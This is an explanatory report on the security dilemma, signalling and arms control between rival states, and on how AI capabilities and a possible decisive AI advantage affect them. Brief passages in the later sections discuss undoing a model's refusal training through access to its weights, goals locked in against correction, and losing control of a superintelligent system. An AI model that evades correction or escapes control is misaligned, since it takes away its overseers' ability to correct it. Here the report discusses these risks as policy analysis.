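# Diplomacy and arms control when states cannot read each other's intentions, and how AI affects them

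## Why rivals' intentions matter and why they are hard to read

Rival states have signed arms treaties, set up hotlines between their capitals and occasionally stopped being rivals, mostly without knowing for certain what the other side wanted. A hypothetical case shows the difficulty they had to overcome. Two neighbours, Norra and Sund, dispute a stretch of border but don't want to fight over it. Norra places air-defence batteries along its side. Norra's generals see these as plainly defensive, because they fire only when another country's aircraft approach. Sund's generals notice that the batteries would also protect a Norran army crossing the border, so they buy missiles with the range to destroy them. Those missiles can also reach Norra's airfields. Norra now has new evidence of hostility, so it orders more batteries.

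Sund's worry is realistic. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

A state's capability is what it can do, and its intention is what it plans to do with its power, now or later. Sund can photograph the batteries but not the plan, which may change anyway when a new government takes over in Norra. So each side prepares for what the other could do. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) and traced it to the absence of any authority above the competing groups. The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he wrote that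 people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians, long afterwards, often find that each side was half right.

According to *To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders escaping what he called "Hobbesian fear", but Herz believed that adversaries could come to see each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. Hans Morgenthau was more pessimistic than both. According to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), he thought conflict so deep in human affairs that better knowledge of an adversary would change little. Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions at all is also disputed.

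Jervis gave the best-known reason for thinking that reading intentions matters, whereas Morgenthau's view implies that it hardly does. In the story Jervis borrowed from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can run off after a rabbit, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will still leave if he doubts his companions enough.

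How much doubt about a rival's restraint will lead a state to arm depends on how much the state values each outcome. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, arming alone 8, mutual arming 4, and holding back alone 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint yields 10p on average and arming yields 8p + 4(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. If the state becomes harder to conquer, so that holding back alone is worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one-third. These figures are illustrative, since *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks the outcomes without assigning them numbers. The paper argues that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that a state that can survive being cheated can trust its rival on weaker evidence.

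A state with preferences like these is a security seeker, which would restrain itself if it believed its rival would too. A greedy state would exploit a rival's restraint even when it is safe itself. For such a state the 8 becomes, say, 12, and in a single encounter restraint is never the better choice, however much it trusts its rival. Sund's problem is that it cannot tell which kind of neighbour it has.

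### When defence is easier than attack

Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases under two conditions. The first is that defence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to hold territory than to destroy the other side's army and take its land. Each side can then answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, so the arms race winds down, and in a crisis neither side gains by striking first. The second is that defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state that only wants security can then protect itself without alarming others, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives warning of its plans. Since each condition may or may not hold, there are four possible worlds.

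| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: security seekers behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but security seekers can often coexist |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; watchful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right-hand cell, and Europe before 1914 the top left. European governments expected quick, decisive offensives, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that these mistaken beliefs about attack and defence caused the damage, and that Europe would have been in the safest of the four cells if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned.

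Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is harder still. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even if the line is blurred, there are clear cases on either side of it. Some examples support Simon. Forts cannot advance into enemy territory, and Russia's broad railway gauge hampered both invading armies and Russia's own armies when they attacked abroad. With nuclear weapons, the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive" are reversed. Missiles on submarines could devastate cities in retaliation but could not easily find other submarines, so they threatened the enemy's deterrent far less than accurate land-based missiles did. Jervis considered secure retaliatory forces on both sides equivalent to a strong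 defence, since neither side has to match everything the other builds.

### Two opposite mistakes

A state that cannot read its rival's intentions can arm against a neighbour that only wanted safety or trust one that meant harm. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, linked each mistake to a model of war. In the spiral model, threats frighten a state that was not aggressive into arming, and the state that made them concludes that they were too mild. In the deterrence model, concessions convince an aggressor that its opponent is weak, so it demands more. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* adds that when the conceding state finally stands firm, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings and goes too far.

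The remedy for either mistake makes the other one worse, which is why hawks and doves find it so hard to settle their quarrel by argument. Jervis observed that they disagree mostly about what the rival wants, and much less about how conflict works.

Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful assume that their rivals know it too. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene to defend itself, because it understood that the United States was no threat. China did intervene, and American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility. The pattern is plausible and the examples are good, but nobody has counted all the judgements that leaders got right. Jervis conceded that scholars study conflict far more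 than they study quiet relationships.

Tension can mount between states that have not misread each other, and in such cases better information would not save the relationship. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly harsh measures through the 1930s, and in Jervis's view the exchange mostly revealed incompatible aims. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes another case, in which a state knows that its precautions will endanger its neighbour and takes them anyway.

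### The means of managing the problem

Norra might begin with reassurance, meaning words or acts intended to convince a rival that one will not attack or exploit it. Khrushchev tried this during the Cuban missile crisis, when he told Kennedy that Soviet leaders understood they could not successfully attack the United States. Or Norra might show restraint by choosing not to build, deploy or use a capability it could have. The two neighbours could also agree to arms control, which limits weapons or their use while they remain rivals. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. Jervis noted that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later, but it relieves present worries and warns of future dangers, which is often enough to make cooperation possible now.

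Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice of military exercises, that lower the risk of states misreading each other without limiting their forces. States may have to rely on these measures more than they used to, now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, has expired and talks between the United States and China on AI are still at an early stage.

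### Where AI comes in

In this report, "AI" covers several different things. Some tools support intelligence and command by sifting images and intercepts or estimating what an adversary will do next. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and software agents can carry out long chains of tasks with little supervision. Many of these tools draw on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the builders of these models are mainly companies.

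Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. An automated defence system could start the fighting by itself, or a decision-support system could shape the advice people use to decide. They also trace how fast AI companies moved towards military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on weapons. Late that year, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements to provide their models for American national security, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

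AI could change this problem in four ways. The first is that outsiders cannot count capability in software. Much of the hope in Jervis's account depends on offensive weapons being slow to build and hard to hide. A trained model is a file, which a government can copy or repurpose without satellites detecting it. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing time used to train and run AI models, is physical and easier to observe. But it is dual-use, so the same data centre can serve a hospital one week and a missile command the next. This puts AI in the top row of Jervis's table, where the innocent and the threatening look alike. There is a little evidence on how people respond. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes war games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national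 security. One group received an estimate of the fictional rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. In the opening round, the two groups' strategies showed no statistically significant difference, though the players without the estimate sought more diplomatic contact and wanted a mutual understanding of each side's capabilities. This is mildly encouraging, but with so few players, the games could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

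Events may also move faster. Erskine and Miller give the examples of autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate unintentionally, and of automated responses to cyberattacks. Cold War hotlines and consultations depended on people having time to talk. Accidents may also be hard to explain away. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts forgive a mistaken shoot-down less readily when a machine was in charge, because they want to punish the rival for delegating the decision. CSIS is less worried, arguing that no senior leader is likely to cede all decision-making to an algorithm in a crisis. This is probably true of the decision to launch a major war, but it is less reassuring about a drone clash that ends before a leader hears of it.

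AI systems may help judge a rival's intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Just Security recalls, Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go, and he could not learn this from a count of missiles. A system trained on past data will give more weight to the indicators that its data happen to contain. People also tend to defer to computer output (automation bias), and Erskine and Miller expect this tendency to grow stronger as models sound more human. But if Jervis is right that leaders habitually exaggerate hostility, human judgement is a low standard to meet, and a machine without national pride might correct it. The CSIS analysts argue that, because wars are rare, a model trained on the past would be slow to predict one from an ordinary signal such as extra surveillance flights. That caution would help prevent spirals of hostility, but it would be a serious fault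 if the rival really was preparing to attack.

Finally, a large lead in AI might shift power abruptly. The closest precedent in this literature is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In the stag hunt example above, a state that holds back while its rival does not gets a payoff of 0. The advocates thought that outcome was far worse. If its payoff is −100, restraint makes sense only if the rival is at least 98 per cent likely to hold back too. If governments come to believe that a few months' lead in AI could decide a contest, perhaps by exposing the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends, they will reason as the advocates did, whether or not the belief is correct. A state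 that expects to fall behind has a further motive to act early. Jervis thought that Germany's conviction in 1914 that its position would worsen with time might have produced a preventive war even without any advantage to striking first.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

No single method can settle how these changes will play out. A model such as the stag hunt shows exactly what follows if states value outcomes in a certain way, but not whether they do. Historians can read what leaders wrote about their rivals, but Jervis warned that a state's true intentions may be impossible to determine even with all the records open. Leaders' predictions are also hard to judge afterward, since a leader who thought war 90 percent likely was not necessarily wrong because peace held. The treaty record provides evidence from real weapons and inspectors, but it makes treaties look somewhat more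 effective than they are, since governments prefer to sign what they already expect to keep.

Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time and see what follows, which is impossible with historical cases, but no country is at stake in them. Researchers can also run a simulated crisis with language models thousands of times. The results bear directly on what those models would advise, but only loosely on what a president would do. Engineers can test whether a sensor or a chip would catch a violation, but not whether a government would agree to install it. The most direct evidence on AI is the conduct of the United States and China since 2024, though this covers only two states and a few years, and most of the private deliberation is still secret.

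## Theories of reassurance between rivals

Sund cannot tell whether Norra is a security seeker or a greedy state, and theorists disagree about whether Norra could do anything to show which it is. Offensive realists hold that doubt about intentions is so hard to remove that a prudent state must assume the worst and compete for power. Their critics, who include other realists, liberals and constructivists, think that a state with good intentions can often show them by doing something that a hostile state would not copy. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) calls these critics "optimists".

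### Why intentions stay hidden

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. His reasoning is easiest to follow in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief he wrote the next year. He first explains why outsiders cannot know a state's intentions directly. Plans for using force are private information, known only to the state itself. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed. Outsiders therefore have to infer the plans from what they can see.

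Rosato doubts that a state can infer a rival's intentions from the kind of state it is. He points out that scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Even knowing a state's goal would not reveal its plans, since a state that wants only security might try to get it by eliminating its rivals. (This is a looser definition of a security seeker than the one in the stag hunt, where such a state prefers mutual restraint by definition.) He doesn't think shared ideology helps either. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers, though the example works only if the Kaiser's Germany counts as liberal. He also thinks democratic leaders can use their inside information and their authority on security to get around a peaceful public.

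The other visible evidence of a state's intentions is its behavior. According to the International Security brief, great powers seldom cut their arsenals deeply, because deep cuts may leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. They also have too many missions to buy only defensive weapons. Rosato argues that joining an institution proves little, because bodies such as the Concert of Europe and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for those who broke the rules. He overstates this, since members of the United Nations do promise in its Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties against themselves, so his conclusion mostly holds for great powers. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader is pursuing the same goals in the same circumstances,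 and circumstances usually change.

States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful so that its victims lower their guard, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter attack. Governments know this, so they discount what their rivals say. Finally, even if a state could read a rival's plans perfectly today, the rival could change its mind or its government next year. Rosato considers this possibility of change by far the worst of the difficulties. He concluded that if China completed its rise, intense security competition with the United States was "virtually inevitable".

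Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, responded to Rosato in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had defended inference from behaviour since the 1990s. Their colleagues, Mark Haas and John Owen, have both written books on how ideology shapes whom leaders fear, so they had a stake in defending ideology as a clue to intentions, which Rosato had rejected. As Yoder and Haynes summarise the optimists' case, arming is risky because it guarantees a spiral of hostility with a rival that might have been friendly, so a very uncertain state may run less risk by cooperating and hoping for the same in return. Some acts are also evidence of intentions. A state that cuts its forces, passes up an easy chance to expand or buys mainly defensive weapons gives up less if it never meant to attack than if it did, so a rational government that sees such an act cannot keep assuming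 the worst as if it had learned nothing.

Rosato (2021) applied his argument to cases in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time and the end of the Cold War. He still maintained that states routinely lack the information that would convince them of a rival's goodwill.

Much of this disagreement is about how confident states must be in each other's intentions before they can cooperate. Rosato has shown, at most, that great powers rarely become sure of each other. This forces them to compete only if they need to be sure before cooperating. If they can cooperate with less confidence, competing by default is a mistake, and possibly a serious one. Scobell and He (2026) warn that Washington risks a self-fulfilling prophecy if it infers Chinese policy from what Beijing might do with its growing capabilities and assumes the worst case.

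### How much trust is enough

Suppose a security seeker gets 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it alone arms, 1 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while its rival arms. These payoffs have the same structure as those in Kydd's model of the security dilemma. (Yoder and Haynes applied the model with each payoff one lower, which changes no choice.) Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is a security seeker. Call it p, and assume for now that security seekers hold back and greedy states arm. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more.

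Sund therefore only needs to think that Norra is at least as likely as not to be a security seeker, rather than be confident of it. Plenty of real rivals might meet that standard. Even if Rosato is right that states know little about each other's intentions, he could be wrong about what they must do as a result.

His conclusion holds again when betrayal does more harm. Suppose the payoff for holding back and being betrayed is −4 instead of 0, which might suit a technology that lets whoever has it dictate terms. Holding back is then worth 3p − 4(1 − p), and p must reach 5/6 before it is the better choice. As in the hydrogen bomb debate, a catastrophic loss pushes the threshold close to certainty. Pessimism about intentions therefore matters a great deal for weapons that could decide a contest at once, but rather little for, say, a limit on artillery near a border.

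The calculation so far leaves out Norra's fear of Sund. Even if Norra is a security seeker, it may arm because it doubts Sund's intentions. Suppose Sund puts the chance that Norra is a security seeker at 0.9, but thinks one security seeker in ten would arm out of fear. The chance that Norra holds back is then only 0.81, just below the threshold of 5/6 (about 0.83). Norra therefore has to convince Sund both that it means well and that it believes Sund means well.

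### Gestures that a greedy state would not copy

A conciliatory gesture can change how much one state trusts another. Suppose Sund starts at p = 1/2 and Norra pulls its missiles back from the border. If 90 per cent of security seekers but only 10 per cent of greedy states would do this, then with equal numbers of each kind, 90 of every 100 states making the gesture would be security seekers. Sund's trust rises to 0.9, which is enough even when the payoff from being exploited is −4. If instead 60 per cent of greedy states would make the gesture, security seekers would be only 90 of every 150 states making it, and trust would rise only to 0.6. That is enough to cooperate over ordinary weapons but far from enough for a decisive technology. For trust to rise from 1/2 to 5/6 when 90 per cent of security seekers make the gesture, no more than 18 per cent of greedy states can make it.

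A costly signal is an act that would be too damaging for a state with hostile aims to imitate. It need not harm an honest sender, and if it does, the harm may deter that sender from signaling. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance is possible when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. In his model of the security dilemma, they always are, because both kinds of state lose equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but only an untrustworthy state also gives up a chance to exploit the rival.

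Offensive realists respond that reassurance faces what Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". A gesture safe enough for a frightened state to risk is also safe enough for a greedy state to fake, so any convincing gesture is too dangerous to make. Kydd's solution is to let the two sides start with lower stakes. In his model they interact twice, and the stakes of the first round can be larger or smaller than those of the second.

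Suppose, for example, that initial trust is only 1/4 and that a greedy state has the payoffs above with the top two swapped, so that it gets 3 for arming alone and 2 for mutual restraint. Each side treats first-round restraint as proof of good intentions and first-round arming as proof of bad ones. The table gives each kind of state's average total payoff over both rounds, depending on what it does in the first.

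| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Security seeker holds back | Security seeker arms | Greedy state holds back | Greedy state arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.69 | 1.31 | 1.63 | 1.38 |
| 3/4 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 3/2 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

In the middle row, a greedy state that holds back has a one in four chance of facing a security seeker. If it does, it gets 2 × 3/4 in the first round and 3 in the second, when it arms against a partner that now trusts it. Otherwise it faces another greedy state and gets 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. Holding back yields 1.88 on average, so it does better to arm at once, which yields 2.13. A security seeker at the same stakes does better to hold back, so restraint in the first round identifies it. At stakes of 1/4, a greedy state would fake restraint to get the larger payoff later, and at 3/2 even a security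 seeker would find restraint too risky.

With these payoffs, the stakes that separate the two kinds lie between 2p and 2p/(1 − 2p) whenever trust is below 1/2. This range never quite closes, which is why Kydd could conclude that genuine security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start. But it narrows as trust falls, so the states that most need reassurance have the smallest range of stakes to choose from. At p = 1/4 it runs from 1/2 to 1, and at p = 1/10 only from 0.20 to 0.25. A government would then have to pick an issue worth between a fifth and a quarter of the main one, without knowing exactly how its rival values either. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, players cooperated markedly less than the model predicts.

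A state's own policy affects how much it can learn from a rival's gesture. The usual advice is to reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a drawback of this advice. The more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason hostile states have to cooperate, so cooperation becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. To some extent, Sund therefore has to choose between getting Norra to behave well now and learning what Norra's aims are.

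Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that existing models make reassurance look easier than it is. Many leave out changes in power. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its aims, because provoking a stronger rival could cut its rise short. In the early 2000s, American observers could see that China had not yet significantly challenged the existing order, but also that a China with hostile aims might have behaved the same way. The dispute over China's intentions has continued. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, answer scholars who see continuity in Beijing's stated aims by pointing out that its tolerance for risk has grown along with its capabilities.

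Honest states also tend to give up more when they reassure than when they threaten. A leader who means to fight over an island loses nothing by publicly swearing to do so, since he will never have to break his word. But if a leader who means no harm cuts his army to prove it, he becomes weaker against every country, including those he was not trying to reassure. Yoder adds that outsiders often cannot tell which issue motivates an act. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, maritime commerce or national identity. The United States would care a good deal about the commerce and very little about the identity, so a China that wanted to control the shipping would have good reason to say its motive was identity.

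Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible, and two of the remedies he discusses are counterintuitive. A declining power can apply limited containment regardless of what the rising power does, so that the rising power can no longer avoid containment by faking friendliness. Or it can withdraw from a region and watch what the rising power does there once it is unconstrained. In both cases, the declining power gives up something in the short term to get better evidence of the rising power's intentions.

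### When a promise will outlive its reasons

Rosato's hardest point was that intentions change. James Fearon and Robert Powell, two American political scientists, analysed a related problem that arises even when neither side doubts the other. Suppose Sund and Norra both know that Sund has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but that Norra's growth will reduce this to 20 per cent in ten years. The disputed land is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10, so fighting now is worth 60 to Sund and 20 to Norra. If Norra promised to leave Sund 65 for good, Norra would keep 35 and both would be better off than in a war. But in ten years fighting will be worth only 10 to Sund, so Norra could break its promise and offer 10, and Sund would have to take it. Sund can foresee this, so it may attack now, even though both sides would be better off if Norra made the promise and kept it.

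This is the commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the state making it will later have reason to break it. More information does not solve the problem, because no one is hiding anything. To be believed, Norra would have to change what it will be able or willing to do later.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to AI. They consider a scenario in which the American lead in AI grows until the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way indefinitely through every form of power. They are not convinced that this is possible, because the United States would have to keep the damage from any retaliation tolerable. But rivals might believe it is possible, and might fear that the United States would use the advantage to threaten their survival as countries, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". A government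 with that fear might attack before the United States gained the advantage, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore benefit from showing that it would leave other countries alone even if it could easily trample them.

Patell and Guest give two reasons to look to the government for reassurance even though companies build the models. The government can buy what it wants from the companies, and rivals may assume the two have close ties whether or not they do. Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

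### Four ways to pay for credibility

Patell and Guest give two reasons why ordinary signals would not easily reassure a rival here. The *power shift problem* is that good behaviour under today's constraints reveals little about behaviour without them, and a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The *type shift problem* is that even a rival that fully trusts the current leaders has to consider that they may be replaced, or may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

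Scholars sort costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Fearon distinguished tied hands from sunk costs, and Kai Quek's later scheme has the four kinds in the table below. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The examples in the table are CSET's, except for the escrow, which comes from Patell and Guest.

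| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at the start | Sunk cost: building large facilities for testing AI systems | Reducible cost: placing AI chips in escrow abroad, and losing them only after an attack |
| Sender pays later | Instalment cost: keeping up checks on AI systems and accounts of the chips in data centres | Tied hands: a public pledge about AI that would be embarrassing to break |

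Patell and Guest think signals of restraint can do little on their own against the fear of a decisive advantage, and the algebra in their appendices shows why. Suppose the leading state would lose 10 units in a preventive war and, if aggressive, expects to gain 100 by conquering its rival later. A restrained state will give up as much as 10 to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive state will give up as much as 110, because the signal also protects its future conquest. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore deter the restrained state too. In Kydd's model, greedy states lose more by showing restraint because they must give up an immediate gain, whereas in this model they only have to wait for it.

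In the right-hand column, the penalty is imposed only on a state that breaks its promise. If the penalty exceeds 100, even the aggressive leader prefers to keep the promise, so both kinds of state make and keep the same one. The rival is then safe even though it has learned nothing about American intentions, provided the penalty really would be imposed. This offers a way to avoid the problem Rosato raises, because the rival needs to understand only the sender's incentives, not its motives.

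A penalty that large is hard to find. A public pledge relies on audiences to punish a leader who breaks it, and American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their country seems to gain. Foreign governments punish by withholding future cooperation, which a state with a decisive advantage might not need. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling as a tyrant would look worse than simply outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt it would be enough alone.

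An escrow would put a state's property at risk as well as its reputation. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the chips would stay useful, the arrangement could run indefinitely, so an aggressor could not simply wait to get its deposit back before attacking. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, though. A state strong enough to overpower a rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back, although it would have to act against the rival and the host at the same time.

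For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. Congress could tighten its control over decisions to use force, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Reforms can also backfire. Rivals would take new rules for secret weapons programmes that draw on AI as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

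### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone. Developers might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use them no matter who asks. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not need to judge American intentions.

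The rival would find it hard to be sure of this guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. The rival would have to check the systems it knew about and establish that there were no others. A model that is poor at weapons work could still contribute to research that leads to weapons. And because AI systems help to build their successors, each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. Patell and Guest are uneasy about this last requirement because it would prevent engineers from correcting a model's goals, and because a method that locked in respect for sovereignty could just as well lock in malicious goals.

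Individual weapons may be easier to constrain. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use, such as being able to fire only in response to an attack. The software in such a weapon would have to recognise an attack, so its owner would have a motive to fake one to make it fire, and an enemy would have a motive to disguise one to prevent it from firing. Geofencing, which disables a missile that enters a particular airspace, is simpler because the missile only has to determine its location.

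Another scheme, automatic degradation, would punish an American first strike by locking or destroying American assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything so intrusive today. A false alarm that switched off a country's military data centres during a crisis could also invite the attack the scheme is meant to prevent.

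### What a rival's doubts are worth

All of this assumes the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. Real governments are not certain, which makes reassurance easier. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival weighs what it would lose in a preventive war against what it would lose by waiting. If it would lose 10 units from war and 200 from being trampled, it will hold off only while it puts the chance of being trampled at 5 per cent or less. A rival certain of the American advantage would therefore have to be at least 95 per cent sure of American restraint.

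Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if it is. The chance of an American advantage is then 20 per cent, and the rival can hold off as long as it is at least 75 per cent sure of American restraint. Diplomacy and institutional reforms that lowered its estimate of the chance of American aggression from 30 to 20 per cent would therefore prevent a war, which they would not have done in the first case. A rival that expects to catch up eventually is even easier to reassure, because the United States only has to keep its promise of restraint until then.

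This is the most persuasive part of Patell and Guest's argument, but the benefit may not last. If AI progress makes a decisive advantage look more likely, doubts about it shrink and the rival needs stronger promises. The United States might also learn too late that its promises were too weak. Work on measures that take years to arrange, such as an escrow or a change in the law, would therefore have to begin while they still looked unnecessary.

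### Sabotage, or an agreement not to race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different plan, based on deterrence. Each great power would warn the others that it would sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, first by cyberattack and, if that failed, by striking data centres. Hendrycks and a co-author wrote the same year that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", a passage that Patell and Guest quote. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

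Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require a state to trust its rival's intentions, which is an advantage if Rosato is right. But the state must know how far its rival has progressed, and act neither too early nor too late. It must also still offer reassurance. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's observation that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" contains a promise not to shoot someone who stops. If China expected American sabotage whatever it did, the threat would give it no reason to hold back. And a government whose data centres have just been disabled may not recognise the sabotage as a limited act of deterrence.

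*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Rivals would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. If they could steal its results, the American lead would vanish, and if they could not, they would have more reason to attack. Losing control of a system able to overpower great-power militaries would also be catastrophic, and hurried development makes that more likely. Even a project that succeeded would give a few people enough power to overthrow American democracy.

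They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed matrix swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't match the situation their text describes.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is more than one in nine.

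Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires far more trust. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control. A United States that cares only about its own survival then goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. The required confidence rises from 11 per cent in the matrix to 90 per cent here because this example treats falling behind as equivalent to extinction, while the matrix treats it as barely worse than being in a race. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore leaves open how much trust is needed, and on the racers' own assumptions they need a great deal. Katzke and Futerman look to verification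 to provide it.

Whether a state counts as greedy about superintelligence depends on how hard its government thinks the technology would be to control. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, winning the race 12 and losing control 0. A state racing alone then expects less than 10 if it puts the chance of losing control above one in six. If it puts the chance lower, it is greedy as far as this technology goes, and trusting its rival would not make it hold back. Two governments could read each other's intentions perfectly and still race because one was more confident that its engineers could keep the technology under control.

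## Arms control theory for states that do not trust each other

In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* explained how rivals could limit their weapons without first convincing each other that they meant well.

In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Schelling and Halperin named three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war happens anyway. States can share these while disliking and suspecting each other. An agreement that serves these interests lasts as long as each side expects to do worse by breaking it, so each side needs a way to check on the other.

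Schelling and Halperin argued that the superpowers had a common interest in military policy itself, where most people expected the conflict to be at its worst. This was bolder than it sounds now. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that an American who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s risked looking soft on communism, though even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as part of defence policy, since a general who wants to prevent an unwanted war has reason to care how nervous the enemy's generals are.

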